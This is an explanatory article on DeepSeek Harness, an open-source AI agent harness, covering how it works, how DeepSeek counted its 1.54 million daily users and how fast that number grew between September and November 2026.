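# DeepSeek Harness: growth in daily users from August to November 2026

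## What DeepSeek Harness is and how it was launched

DeepSeek Harness is a free, open-source program that lets an AI model use tools and carry out long tasks on a person's computer. DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released it on August 13, 2026 and first published user numbers in early November. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Harness Releases DAU Data for First Time, Topping 1.5 Million* (2026) reports 271,000 daily users at the end of September, 429,000 on October 7 and 1.54 million on November 4.

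DeepSeek also makes AI models, which are large neural networks that take in text and produce text in reply. Its V4 family, from April 2026, has a large model, V4-Pro, and a smaller, cheaper one, V4-Flash. Developers measure the text going in and out of a model in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. V4-Pro can take in a million tokens at once, which Fortune (2026) equates with roughly 750,000 words.

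A model outputs only text, so it needs other software to open a spreadsheet, run a calculation on it or save a file. This software, called the harness, gives the model tools, keeps the record of the work and runs the model step by step. A model that works through a task in this way, over many steps and with tools, is an agent. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek正式开源Harness*, a launch-day story for the Chinese news site DoNews, described the release as the layer that connects a model to files, web pages, other agents and the terminal (the window where a user types commands to the computer). The story stressed that DeepSeek had not released a new model or a simple program for sending messages to one.

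### One task, step by step

Suppose a user has a spreadsheet of last year's sales and wants a one-page report on where sales fell. They open Harness, select the folder containing the file and type the request in ordinary language.

Harness first assembles a message for the model containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of the available tools, with a description of how to call each one. It sends this message through an API, the connection a program uses to send requests to a model on a company's servers. Harness also sends an API key, a secret code that identifies the account to be charged.

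The model has not yet received the spreadsheet's contents, so a sensible first reply is a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs. Here it might be a command that prints the column names and the first few rows. Before Harness runs the command, the call passes through two separate controls, according to an article on the developer site Habr. Approval determines whether the user has to confirm the action, and the sandbox limits which files and other resources the action can reach. Harness has both because an approval window alone would not stop a confirmed command from accessing the wrong folder.

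Once the command has run on the user's computer, Harness records the result and sends the model a new request that includes it. The model can then reply with a short script that adds up sales by region and quarter. If the script fails because a column contains text instead of numbers, Harness sends the error message back to the model, which produces a corrected script. The user does not have to copy anything between windows. The cycle continues until the model replies with a finished report and no further tool calls.

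Programmers call this cycle the agent loop. In Harness, a step is one model request plus its tool calls and their results, and a turn is everything from the user's message to the end of the work on it. DeepSeek's product page has a sample record of a very small turn, in which the user asks Harness to print one line of text through the terminal, read two short files and give a one-word answer. Even this takes three tool calls and at least two model requests, one to produce the calls and another to produce the answer after the results arrive.

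Because of this repetition, an agent processes far more tokens than the length of its final report would suggest. A model API normally takes a list of messages and returns a reply, so each new request has to include the earlier conversation along with the latest result. If the first request for the sales report is 10,000 tokens long and every step adds 2,000, ten requests add up to 190,000 tokens of input, although the conversation at the end is only 28,000 tokens long. At the price of $0.14 per million input tokens that noze's *DeepSeek Harness* (2026) recorded for V4-Flash three days after the launch, this input would cost a single user under three cents, even with no discount for repeated text.

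### The release of August 13

DeepSeek created the public code repository at 11:56 UTC (7:56 p.m. in China) on August 13. The Harness team announced the software as version 0.1, a "developer preview". The financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) republished the announcement in full as *DeepSeek Harness 开发者预览版*. DeepSeek released the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it for free, including in commercial products.

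To start the first version, users had to install Node.js, a free program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, then open a terminal and type `npx @deepseek-ai/dsh web`. The command downloaded and started Harness, and the interface appeared as a page in the browser. The user's own computer served the page, by default at 127.0.0.1:3080. A desktop version that doesn't require users to open a terminal came later.

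This was reasonable for the narrow intended audience. DeepSeek's launch page offered the preview to "agent harness developers worldwide", meaning people who build this kind of software themselves. That is a much smaller group than programmers in general, let alone office workers. The press immediately compared Harness with finished products. TechNode's *Against Claude Cowork, DeepSeek opens its open-source Harness to developers* (2026) compared it with an agent product from the American AI company Anthropic, while other outlets compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming. The technology site i-SCOOP found that Harness covered the essentials of a coding agent and could inspect and edit files, run commands, search the web, keep a plan and hand parts of a job to other agents. But Claude Code already worked in several code editors, on phones and in the workplace chat program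 Slack, whereas Harness had only a local browser page, a version without a graphical interface and a toolkit for the Python programming language.

DeepSeek was open about the software being unfinished. The README, the repository's introductory file, warned in capitals that "THERE WILL BE COMPATIBILITY-BREAKING CHANGES," meaning updates that stop something, such as a plugin or a settings file, from working until somebody adapts it. The team's Chinese announcement likewise said that many details needed polish and that the core plugins and basic interfaces would change quickly. The launch also showed signs of haste. When noze examined the repository on August 16, it had no formally marked releases, and the newest downloadable package did not match any version in the code's public history.

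The program was free, but DeepSeek charged for the use of its models. In the same week, the company took V4-Pro out of preview and announced higher prices. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek built a Claude Code rival, then quadrupled its prices*, a million output tokens from V4-Pro would cost $3.96 at peak times from August 16, up from $0.87, though noze still saw the old price that day. DeepSeek had a commercial interest in offering a free harness because everyone who ran it on the company's models would pay for tokens.

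### "Everything is a plugin"

A plugin adds or replaces a function of a program without changing its source code. Most programs that accept plugins have a fixed core, which the plugins extend. In Harness, even the agent loop is a plugin, as are the model connection, tools, session records, storage, task scheduling and visible interface. A small underlying system called Cordis loads and unloads the plugins and tracks the dependencies between them.

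*A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability* (Shi, Zhang and Cui, 2026), a paper by researchers at DeepSeek and Peking University, explains the reasons for this design. It begins with the problems that arise when people change software while it is running. One example is Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. Of its 100 most-installed extensions, 87 contain executable code, and removing any of these after it has started means restarting the process that runs all the extensions. This is a nuisance in an editor, but in a harness a restart can interrupt an agent halfway through a long job and erase whatever the process was holding in memory.

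Shi and colleagues set two requirements for avoiding this. First, when a component leaves, the system must be able to undo every change that the component made to its shared surroundings. Cordis does this by storing, with each change, the operation that reverses it. Second, components must declare what they need from one another, so that the system can switch them on and off as those needs are met or stop being met. Cordis monitors these dependencies and starts a plugin only when everything it needs is available. Shi and colleagues also anticipate harnesses that rewrite parts of themselves while serving users, with little or no human oversight. DeepSeek's product page has a modest example of something similar, in which a user asks for a floating countdown timer and the agent takes under five and a half minutes to write the plugin, install it and check that it works.

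Developers can make large changes to Harness with small edits. For example, noze found that the agent loop is one entry in a configuration file. A developer who wants a different loop, such as one in which a second model checks each result before the next step, can write it as a plugin and change that entry without altering the rest of the program. The four modes that came with version 0.1 are different selections of plugins. Standard mode has the full set of tools. Minimal mode has only a terminal tool and a file editor, for testing models under bare conditions. In code mode, the model writes a small program that calls several tools at once, which can reduce five round trips to one. Creator mode is for building new plugins and modes.

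The session record is stricter than an ordinary chat history. Harness only adds to it, and it must include everything the model receives, from the standing instructions to the result of each tool call. A user can therefore resume an interrupted job, branch off from an earlier point or trace a wrong figure in the sales report back to the command that produced it.

The slogan slightly overstates how open the software is. DeepSeek's documentation lists 56 internal services. By noze's count, it labels 26 as intended extension points and 29 as core, and puts the agent loop in its own category. The session record and the list of tools are core services. They are technically plugins, but DeepSeek has not marked them for outsiders to extend. The connection to the model, however, is an intended extension point, which affects any attempt to count users.

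### Where the program runs, and whose model it uses

Harness runs on the user's own machine, which also holds the sales spreadsheet, runs the scripts and stores the session record. The model usually runs in a data centre and receives only what Harness sends it. DeepSeek wrote the program but does not operate each copy the way a company operates a website, so it can readily observe only the requests that reach its official API and the accounts behind them.

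Those requests arrive only if the user has chosen DeepSeek's models. According to a guide by the software vendor Verdent, a fresh installation has no model set up. The user can enter a DeepSeek API key in the settings and start immediately. This is the easiest way to set up the program, and its design encourages it. i-SCOOP reported that Harness prompts for a DeepSeek key on first launch and that some functions, including web search, stay locked without one.

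The built-in list of providers also includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, and Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, and users can add any other service that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. Some model providers have published instructions for this, including Opper in *DeepSeek Harness*. Users can also run a model on their own hardware by changing the address to which Harness sends its requests. Although noze found nothing in the code made specifically for this, i-SCOOP mentions an early tester who got it working on a machine with several graphics processors.

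The published figures, including the 1.54 million, cover only users of DeepSeek's official API, as the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 (TMTPost) noted in *DeepSeek Harness首次披露*. Suppose three people use Harness on the same day. One has entered a DeepSeek key, another pays Anthropic to use a Claude model, and the third uses DeepSeek's V4-Flash on another company's servers, which is possible because DeepSeek releases the V4 models openly. Only the first person is counted.

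## What DeepSeek announced and whom it counted

DeepSeek published the 1.54 million figure twice, first in Chinese and three days later in English. Much of the English coverage is based on the second announcement, but the first is clearer about who counts as a user.

### The two announcements

The Harness team posted its update on the evening of Thursday, November 5. 刘 (2026) reported the numbers in *DeepSeek Harness 官宣日活达154万，日消耗92 万亿Token*, on the website of 第一财经, Yicai Global's Chinese-language sister, by 10:57 p.m. The story describes the count as covering users of the official API ("以使用官方 API 的用户为统计范围"). DoNews and TMTPost printed the same phrase the next morning, so all three very probably copied it from the team's post.

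Much of the post was an appeal to plugin developers. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek Harness日活达154万，第三方插件增至3.5万个* (2026), the team promised a more stable plugin interface, better plugin security and an official marketplace. It also asked developers to register interest in a support programme that would offer them free tokens, technical exchange and publicity. DoNews adds that the team invited start-ups and larger companies to offer their own products through Harness. The user figures helped this appeal, since developers prefer to build for a program that already has an audience. DeepSeek therefore had a reason to lead with a large number, though that doesn't make the number wrong.

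DeepSeek followed with an English announcement on X on Sunday, November 8. As Zhang (2026) describes it in *DeepSeek Harness reports over 1.5 million daily active users*, for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the announcement gave the same user count for the same date and the same plans for plugin authors. Bloomberg's report, which Deccan Chronicle ran in India as *DeepSeek's AI Agent Platform Hits 1.54 Million Daily Users* (2026), presents the X post as the disclosure, but Yicai Global had covered the Chinese post in English two days before it.

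Bloomberg also worded the scope more loosely than the Chinese phrase, as "the number of users connecting to its own servers". A copy of Harness could connect to a DeepSeek server to send a technical report, for example, without ever using a DeepSeek model. Under the Chinese wording, its owner would not count. The Chinese phrase is the better guide because several outlets reproduced it independently of Bloomberg's paraphrase.

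The Chinese reports apply the scope to the November figure, while Bloomberg applies it to the figure of 271,000 for the end of September. Together, these reports suggest that DeepSeek used the same scope for both figures. Sacra, which publishes research on companies, also applies it to both. 凤凰网 reports that the token total has the same scope.

Details changed as outlets retold the story. According to the Chinese post, about 60% of active users had made or installed a third-party plugin. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek Harness日活154万、日均92万亿token，要靠插件生态叫板硅谷* (2026), which retells the Bloomberg report, makes the much stronger claim that 60% had built one themselves.

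### What DeepSeek can observe

The user who wants a report on last year's sales does not become visible to DeepSeek's model service just by starting Harness. The program needs a network connection on its first run to download its software packages, according to CometAPI's *How to install and deploy DeepSeek Harness locally*, but after that the interface can work with no outside traffic except calls to the model.

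The first such call could add the user to the count. DeepSeek's server checks the API key, finds the account it belongs to, runs the model, adds up the tokens for billing and returns the reply.

To provide this service, DeepSeek has to process the key, the time, the choice of model, the number of tokens and the text, including any spreadsheet rows that Harness has passed on. The server also receives the internet address the request came from. This usually indicates the user's country, although a company network or a virtual private network (a service that routes traffic through another location) can hide the country. DeepSeek cannot tell from the request how many people are using the computer.

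DeepSeek has a second, smaller channel for collecting data from Harness. In its *Data Processing Statement* (2026) for Harness, DeepSeek promises to keep conversations, tool records, file locations and API keys on the user's device by default, and not to upload them without consent. This promise makes most sense if it refers to stored records, because a request to a remote model has to include part of the conversation. However, DeepSeek reserves the right to collect "anonymized configuration information and project lists" for troubleshooting and improving the product. Users can switch these reports off or direct them to another address, so the reports would be a poor basis for counting people, and nothing in the announcements suggests that DeepSeek used them.

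The harder problem is telling Harness apart from everything else that uses the official API. The same key works in a chat program, a home-made script or a rival harness, and DeepSeek has to separate these requests before it can count Harness users at all. It could do so in several ways:

- Programs commonly attach a line to each request that names the software sending it. DeepSeek could look for Harness's name there. But anyone can edit open-source code, so a modified copy might drop the name and another program might imitate it.
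- Harness requests probably begin with recognisable standing instructions and tool descriptions. A plugin can change these, and the users who customise Harness most would be the easiest to miss.
- DeepSeek could mark keys that people create while setting up Harness. A person who later used such a key in another program would still look like a Harness user.

DeepSeek has not disclosed which method it uses. The *Data Processing Statement*, the *Safe Use Policy*, the product page and the README do not describe one. Because the code is open, a developer can inspect what a copy of Harness sends, but DeepSeek does the sorting and counting on its own servers, under rules it has not published.

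### Who is missing and who may count twice

Even if DeepSeek recognises every Harness request, it still has to decide what counts as one user. The natural choice is an account, since DeepSeek bills accounts. It could also count API keys, although one account may have several, or installed copies of the program, although each copy would then have to send its own identifier.

The table shows what the user count for a single day would be under each rule. It assumes that one request is enough to make a user active, which DeepSeek has not confirmed.

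| Situation on one day | People | Counting accounts | Counting keys | Counting installations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person uses only a Claude model in Harness | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One person uses a DeepSeek model on another company's servers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten customers of a reseller that forwards requests to DeepSeek with a single key | 10 | 1 | 1 | up to 10 |
| One person has two accounts, each with its own key, on one computer | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
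| Five colleagues share a key on five computers | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Five colleagues have separate keys under one company account | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| One person uses the same key on a laptop and an office computer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A scheduled task runs while its owner is on holiday | 0 at the keyboard | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The official-API rule excludes the people in the first two rows, however DeepSeek defines a user. The setup in the second row is not unusual. The hosting company DeepInfra, for example, has instructions for using Harness with the copy of V4-Pro it hosts.

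People who mix services are harder to classify. Someone who mostly uses Claude but spends ten minutes on V4-Flash has used the official API that day and should count. Someone who does all their work with Claude but keeps a DeepSeek key for web search, one of the functions i-SCOOP found locked without one, might also count. That depends on whether DeepSeek treats a search request as use of the official API.

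A developer can even end up using both a reseller and DeepSeek by accident. APIYI, which resells access to AI models, explains how to send Harness requests through its own service, but warns that the Python software kit ignores this setting and uses DeepSeek's official service by default. A developer with keys for both could therefore use APIYI in the browser and DeepSeek in a script, and count as a user only because of the script.

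If a reseller runs the open model on its own machines, its customers are missing from the count, as DeepInfra's are. If it forwards their requests to DeepSeek under its own account, DeepSeek may count them all as one user, or miss them if the reseller's software removes whatever marks a request as coming from Harness. DeepSeek's general *Privacy Policy* also treats its own users separately from people who use applications that outside developers build on its platform. DeepSeek may have no direct relationship with those people and no reliable way to tell them apart.

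If DeepSeek counts accounts, people who use both a private account and a work account on the same day raise the count by appearing twice, while a five-person team sharing one key lowers it by appearing once. DeepSeek could correct some of this by comparing contact details, payment details or internet addresses, but it has not said whether it does. Internet addresses don't reliably tell people apart, because colleagues in one office often share one.

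It is unclear whether someone counts as an active user on days when Harness only runs their scheduled tasks. Harness also has a headless mode, which works without a visible interface and which APIYI recommends for automation scripts and batch jobs. If a shop owner sets Harness to summarise the previous day's orders at six every morning, the computer sends requests to DeepSeek every day, including holidays, and continues for weeks after the owner has stopped reading the summaries. On the server, these requests can look the same as a person's. DeepSeek could exclude them by requiring some sign of human input, but it has announced no such requirement.

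The count of daily users also depends on when a day starts and ends. If the server counts any request as activity, a job that runs from 11 p.m. to 2 a.m. makes its owner active on two dates. This will happen more often with agents that work for hours without supervision than with chat programs. For users outside China, the result also depends on the time zone, which DeepSeek did not give.

The count of 1.54 million leaves out everybody who uses Harness through other services, but it is not necessarily a minimum, because the counted users may not all be different people. Extra accounts and unattended tasks push the count above the number of people using Harness through the official API, while shared keys and resellers push it below. No published figure indicates which effect is larger. The number is best read as a count of active users, as DeepSeek's systems define them, within one part of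 the Harness audience.

### One day or a seven-day average

The reports also disagree on whether the headline number describes a single day. A seven-day average is the mean of the daily counts over the week ending on the stated date. It evens out differences between weekdays and weekends, but when use is rising quickly, it falls below the latest day's count because it includes the smaller numbers from earlier in the week.

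Sources that specify the period each figure covers agree on September but differ on November. TMTPost labels the 271,000 for September 30 a seven-day daily average and gives the 1.54 million for "11月4日单日", the single day of November 4. Radar Digital's *DeepSeek Harness reaches 1.54 million daily users* (2026) also calls the 271,000 a seven-day average and dates the 1.54 million to November 4. Yicai Global instead describes all three figures as covering weeks ending on September 30, October 7 and November 4. If DeepSeek compared an average with a single day, the growth would look somewhat faster than it was.

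TMTPost's second sentence introduces the measure as "daily active users (seven-day daily average)" and then gives the values for all three dates. Read naturally, the label covers all three values, which agrees with Yicai Global but contradicts TMTPost's opening sentence. The word for "single day" is also missing from the otherwise very similar sentences in 刘 and DoNews. TMTPost may have taken the word from a label on one of the team's charts, or an editor may have added it to explain "as of November 4".

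The dates suggest that the figures are weekly. DeepSeek launched Harness on Thursday, August 13. The seventh week from launch ended on September 30, the eighth on October 7 and the twelfth on November 4, so a company that tracked its product this way would get these dates. But this is weak evidence, because November 4 was also the last full day before the announcement, and DeepSeek could have chosen the same weekday in earlier weeks for the other two dates.

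All three numbers are probably seven-day averages, but the published wording is not conclusive. This is more certain for the September figure of 271,000. The desktop version came out on September 29, so a seven-day average for September 30 covers five days before the release, the release day and the day after. Bloomberg's description of 271,000 as the level "right after" the desktop release is therefore misleading.

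DoNews' *DeepSeek Harness日活达154万，插件生态超3.5万个* (2026), a short item that the site labels as AI-generated, reports growth of 545% since the desktop release, but the rise from 271,000 to 1.54 million daily users is 468%. The 545% figure would imply a start of about 239,000 if it refers to users, or about 14 trillion tokens a day if it refers to tokens. Neither starting figure appears in the other coverage, and an automatically written summary is weak evidence for either.

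### What DeepSeek left out

Neither the Chinese nor the English coverage includes a breakdown of users by country. DeepSeek could estimate one from IP addresses, which would help show whether Harness is used mainly in China or has a large audience abroad.

The coverage also doesn't report retention, the share of users who come back after a given time. Without it, 1.54 million daily users could mean 1.54 million people who use Harness every day or about 10.8 million who each use it once a week. A count of weekly or monthly users would narrow this range, but DeepSeek didn't give one. It also didn't say how many of the November users were new, which matters because Harness had been available as a desktop program for only five weeks.

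The official API charges by the token, so somebody presumably paid for many of these users, but DeepSeek did not publish the number of paying accounts, the typical bill or how much use it covered itself through promotions. It also did not report how many people used the desktop program and how many used the browser page or ran automated scripts. Radar Digital notes that the company did not say how token use was divided among activities.

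Amplifying, a site that tracks coding agents, says no outside auditor has confirmed the figures, and Radar Digital also found no sign of an audit. An auditor would need access to DeepSeek's server records to check the total. The auditor would also have to test the sorting rule, for example by sending known requests from Harness and other programs and checking which ones were counted.

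## How fast the number of daily users grew

The number of daily users grew 5.7-fold in five weeks, from 271,000 at the end of September to 1.54 million on November 4. If growth was steady, the number doubled about every 14 days. But DeepSeek has published only three counts, all from the second half of the twelve weeks between the launch and November 4.

### The published figures

| Date | Days since launch | Daily users | Change since the previous count |
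|---|---|---|---|
| August 13 | 0 | no count published | – |
| September 30 | 48 | 271,000 | – |
| October 7 | 55 | 429,000 | +158,000 in 7 days |
| November 4 | 83 | 1,540,000 | +1,111,000 in 28 days |

DeepSeek does not seem to have published a newer count. Amplifying's profile of Harness, with details checked on November 9, also gives the November 4 figure.

There is also no known figure for the first six weeks. DoNews, which followed the Harness team's post closely, gives the dates of the launch and the desktop release and then goes straight to the count for November 4. If the September figure is a seven-day average, as most of the coverage suggests, it covers September 24 to 30, the seventh week after the launch. Use before then could have followed very different paths:

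- If the number of daily users rose in a straight line from zero, Harness was gaining about 42,000 of them a week. The gain of 158,000 in the week to October 7 would then be a sharp acceleration.
- If it grew by the same percentage every week as it did on average after September 30, the first week's average was about 34,000. The end of September would then be an ordinary point on a curve that was already steep.
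- If curious developers pushed the number to about 270,000 in August and it stayed there, growth had stalled for weeks before it started again.

All three growth paths end at 271,000 daily users. Any judgment of what the desktop release achieved depends heavily on which path is closest to the truth, and DeepSeek could settle this by publishing the August counts.

### Growth rates and doubling times

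Three formulas are enough to compare periods of different lengths:

- Growth factor = later count ÷ earlier count
- Weekly growth rate = (growth factor)^(7 ÷ number of days) − 1
- Doubling time = number of days × ln 2 ÷ ln(growth factor)

The second formula gives the constant weekly percentage growth that would turn the earlier count into the later one. The third divides the length of the period by the number of doublings, which is ln(growth factor) / ln 2, where ln is the natural logarithm.

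Over the whole 35-day period, the number of daily users grew from 271,000 to 1,540,000, a factor of 5.68. That is about 2.5 doublings, or one every 14 days (35 ÷ 2.5). The weekly growth rate was 5.68^(7 ÷ 35) − 1, or about 42%.

The October 7 count makes it possible to split the period in two:

| Period | Growth factor | Users added per week | Weekly growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
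| September 30 to October 7 | 1.58 | 158,000 | 58% | 10.6 days |
| October 7 to November 4 | 3.59 | 278,000 on average | 38% | 15.2 days |
| Whole period | 5.68 | 254,000 on average | 42% | 14.0 days |

Growth therefore slowed in percentage terms, but Harness still added more users each week because each percentage applied to a larger number of users. An increase of 58% on 271,000 is 158,000 users, while 38% on 429,000 is slightly more, and 38% on a million would be 380,000.

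The slowdown is less certain than it looks in the table. The first row covers a single week, and the desktop release came just before it. Suppose the release lifted the count to about 430,000 on September 30 and it then stayed level for a week. The seven-day averages could still be 271,000 and 429,000, and the formula would give a doubling time of 10.6 days. The second row averages growth over four weeks, some of which could have been very fast and others very slow. It would be safest to treat the 14 days as a summary of the whole period and not to read much into the difference between its two parts.

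Rounding has almost no effect on these results and matters far less than how the counts are defined. DeepSeek gave the November figure to the nearest 10,000 and the earlier two to the nearest 1,000, which leaves the doubling time for the whole period uncertain by less than a tenth of a day.

### The September baseline

If the figure of 271,000 is a seven-day average, only its last two days, September 29 and 30, could include desktop users. September 29 probably included few, because 第一财经's *DeepSeek Harness v0.2预览版正式发布* (2026), a short news item announcing the new version and its installers for Mac and Windows, appeared at 8:19 p.m. that day.

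The seven-day average of 271,000 includes September 30, the first full day after the desktop release, which may have raised it. The seven daily counts add up to about 1.9 million (7 × 271,000). If September 30 was already as busy as the average day of the following week, with 429,000 users, the other six days averaged about 245,000. If the release had no effect that day, the other six averaged about 271,000. Under these assumptions, the number of daily users just before the release was between about 245,000 and 271,000.

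The 271,000 baseline therefore mostly reflects use before the release, and is slightly high if the new version attracted people immediately. Measured from 245,000, the rise to 1.54 million would be 6.3-fold instead of 5.7-fold. DeepSeek's series compares use from mostly before the desktop release with use five weeks later, so it doesn't show how quickly an existing desktop audience grew.

### What averaging does to the growth rate

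When growth is steady, a seven-day average is close to the count on the middle day of the week, three days before the stated date. If all three published figures are averages, they all lag by about three days, so the growth factors hardly change. The count for November 4 itself would then be higher than the published 1.54 million. At 38% a week, or about 4.7% a day, three more days of growth would bring it to nearly 1.8 million.

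TMTPost, however, labels the November figure as a single day. If that is right and the earlier two are averages, the comparison is uneven. The time from the middle of the October week (October 4) to November 4 is 31 days, during which the count rose 3.59-fold, or about 4.2% a day. Going back three days from November 4 at that rate gives the seven-day average that would match the earlier figures:

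1,540,000 ÷ 1.042³ ≈ 1,360,000

On this reading, the rise from September 30 was about fivefold, and the doubling time was 15 days instead of 14. The weekly growth rate after October 7 was about 33% instead of 38%, so the slowdown was sharper. Growth was very fast either way, so the disagreement over averaging does not change the main finding.

The calculation assumes that the number of daily users changes over the week only because of growth. But November 4 was a Wednesday, and if people use Harness mostly for work, a Wednesday count would be above the weekly average even without growth. The comparable average would then be lower than 1.36 million.

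Public holidays distort the series in a similar way. China's Mid-Autumn Festival fell on September 25, and the National Day holiday ran from October 1 to 7, the same week the second figure covers. The week to November 4 had no such holiday. If many users were Chinese office workers, the first two counts were unusually low, and part of the later growth was people returning to work. But hobbyists might have had more time for Harness during the holidays, which would have had the opposite effect. Without a breakdown by country or type of use, there is no good way to correct for either effect.

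### Checking the published growth claims

Most press descriptions of the growth are consistent with the three counts. Radar Digital wrote that the audience became "almost six times larger" in just over a month, and 凤凰网 also reported nearly sixfold growth. The final count was 5.7 times the first, so both descriptions are fair roundings if they compare those two counts. 刘 and TMTPost reported an increase of more than a million daily users in a month. The count rose by 1.27 million in the 35 days from September 30 and by 1.11 million in the 28 days from October 7, so the claim is correct from either starting date.

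The Taiwanese technology newspaper Digitimes gives a more confusing version. In *DeepSeek Harness active users quadruple as plugin ecosystem expands*, Chang (2026) describes the number of users as "more than quadrupling in less than three months". That period matches the 83 days since the launch, but Harness had no users before then, and growth from zero can't be expressed as a percentage or multiple. Bloomberg's report in Deccan Chronicle probably explains the mismatch. It states that Harness reached 1.54 million daily users less than three months after its debut, and then gives the figure of 271,000 for the end of September. Combining the first period with the growth since September would produce a sentence like Chang's.

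The word "quadrupling" may come from a common mistake with percentages. The count rose from 271,000 to 1.54 million, an increase of 468%, or 4.7 times the starting number, but the final count is 5.7 times the starting number because it includes the original users. Chang's statement is true in the narrow sense that the count more than quadrupled in five weeks, which is less than three months, but it makes the growth look much slower than it was. A count that quadruples in 83 days doubles about every 41 days, while the count in DeepSeek's figures doubled about every 14 days.

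The machine-written item on DoNews errs in the other direction if its 545% growth since the desktop release starts from 271,000 users. But the percentage implies a starting count of 239,000, which could be genuine. It could be the seven-day average ending on September 29, the day of the release, which would include September 23 instead of September 30. For that average to be 239,000, the count on September 30 would have to be about 225,000 higher than on September 23. Counts of roughly 200,000 on September 23 and 430,000 on September 30 would fit, and 430,000 is close to the average for the following week.

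The Harness team may have calculated the 545% from a count it did not otherwise publish, and the automatic summary may have picked up that percentage. Alternatively, the software that wrote the summary may have made a mistake. DoNews' longer story on the announcement does not include the percentage. The choice of starting count has little effect on the speed of growth, since a start of 239,000 on September 29 would shorten the doubling time from 14.0 to 13.4 days.

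### Why three points cannot support a forecast

If the number of daily users kept growing at its recent rate of 38% a week, it would pass the world's population in mid-May 2027. Growth has to slow before then, but the three counts are very little help in predicting when.

One common way to model a slowdown is an S-shaped curve, which starts off growing by a nearly constant percentage and flattens as it approaches a ceiling. Its formula is

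N(t) = K ÷ (1 + A × e^(−rt))

where N is the number of daily users, t is the number of days since September 30, K is the ceiling, r sets the speed of the early growth and A sets the starting level. With K at 2.33 million, A at 7.59 and r at 0.077, the curve goes through all three of DeepSeek's figures. This looks impressive but is no evidence that the curve is right. It has three adjustable numbers, and here there are only three points to match.

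Other curves match the last two points just as well. The table compares the S-shaped curve with growth by a constant percentage and growth by a constant number of users after October 7. It assumes the published figures are comparable.

| Assumption | October 14 | October 21 | October 28 | November 4 | December 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same percentage every week | 591,000 | 813,000 | 1.12 million | 1.54 million | 5.53 million |
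| Same number of new users every week | 707,000 | 985,000 | 1.26 million | 1.54 million | 2.65 million |
| S-shaped curve | 650,000 | 929,000 | 1.24 million | 1.54 million | 2.20 million |

The three paths stay close together in October, but by December 2 the highest is two and a half times the lowest. This range is still too narrow, because all three paths assume smooth growth. The count might have risen quickly to 1.4 million by mid-October and barely changed since, in which case use could already have peaked by early November. Or it might have stayed near 500,000 for weeks and risen sharply just before the announcement, in which case even 5.5 million might be too low for December.

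The ceiling of the S-shaped curve also depends heavily on the unresolved question about averaging, namely whether TMTPost was right to add the word for "single day". If the comparable figure for November 4 is 1.36 million instead of 1.54 million, the ceiling falls from 2.3 million to about 1.8 million.

DeepSeek also chose when to publish, and companies tend to announce user numbers after strong months. The growth rate in October could be typical of Harness or the highest the program will ever have.

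Weekly counts for October would show whether growth was speeding up or slowing down when DeepSeek made its announcement. A single count for early December would help test the three paths in the table, since a result near 2.2 million would be hard to reconcile with continued growth of 38% a week.

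## What may have driven the growth

The desktop version, which DeepSeek released on September 29, is the most plausible main cause of the growth. It made Harness usable for people who have never opened a terminal, and it led them to the official API, where DeepSeek counts them. But the evidence for this is mostly the timing, and several other things changed in the same weeks. DeepSeek gave desktop users free credit, released two new versions of its cheaper model and kept updating the program, while outside developers wrote thousands of plugins.

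| Date | What changed | Position relative to the published counts |
|---|---|---|
| September 10 | V4.1-Flash model, lower prices, Harness 0.1.5 | Two weeks before the first counted week |
| Around September 25 | Unannounced desktop build | During the week of the first count (271,000) |
| September 29 | Harness 0.2, with the desktop version, account sign-in, free credit and a plugin page | One day before the end of that week |
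| October 6 | Reported end of the free credit | One day before the second count (429,000) |
| October 17 | V4.1-Flash-1017 model | Ten days after the second count |
| By October 21 | Experimental tab for finding plugins | Two weeks before the third count (1.54 million) |

### The desktop version

Some people had the desktop version before DeepSeek announced it. Around September 25, a download link spread on social media, and reporters at the Chinese AI news site 机器之心 used it to install the program. Their article, which 华尔街见闻 republished, describes a nightly build, a frequently updated test version that may have unfinished features. A GitHub user had examined the Mac file and found DeepSeek's company name in its digital signature, so the build was genuine. The average for the week to September 30 could include a few of its users, but most people would not have known it existed.

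The official release, version 0.2, followed on September 29 with installers for Mac and Windows. Users no longer had to set up a developer environment, according to 智东西's *刚刚，DeepSeek Harness桌面端上线，梁文锋开送Token了* (2026). The table compares the steps to a first task before and after the release.

| Step | Version 0.1 | Desktop version |
|---|---|---|
| Install the program | Install Node.js, open a terminal and type a command | Download an installer and run it |
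| Connect a model | Create an API key on DeepSeek's developer site, copy it and paste it into the settings | Sign in with a DeepSeek account, or paste a key |
| Pay for the first task | Use the balance of the developer account | Use the same balance, which included free credit for eligible users until October 6 |
| Start work | Select a folder and type the request | Select a folder and type the request |

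The new route saves a few minutes for a programmer who already has Node.js, but an office worker might never have got past the first step of the old one. The desktop version is also easier to return to, because users can open it like any other application. With version 0.1, they had to go back to the terminal whenever the program was not already running.

Account sign-in matters for the published numbers because it affects whose model people use. 爱范儿's *DeepSeek Harness桌面版实测* (2026), a hands-on test, found that signing in connects Harness to the user's account on DeepSeek's developer platform and spends the balance there, but does not import conversations from DeepSeek's chat app. Users can still enter an API key or add another company's model, but those who have never heard of API keys will probably sign in, which sends their requests to the official API. Version 0.1 already encouraged people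 to use that API by asking for a DeepSeek key, and sign-in made doing so much easier.

The count could therefore grow faster than total use of Harness. Suppose 100 people use the program on a given day, 60 through the official API and 40 through other services. If 20 of those 40 sign in to the desktop version to try DeepSeek's model, the count rises from 60 to 80, although the total number of users is still 100.

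Harness could also gain users from among DeepSeek's existing customers. Programmers who used the official API through a rival agent would count as Harness users only once they switched, which was easy because they already had an account and probably a balance. DeepSeek said on September 29 that Harness was already the most popular coding agent among official-API users by measures such as daily users and daily sessions. 智东西 reported this claim without figures for the other agents, so it is unclear how many API users had yet to switch.

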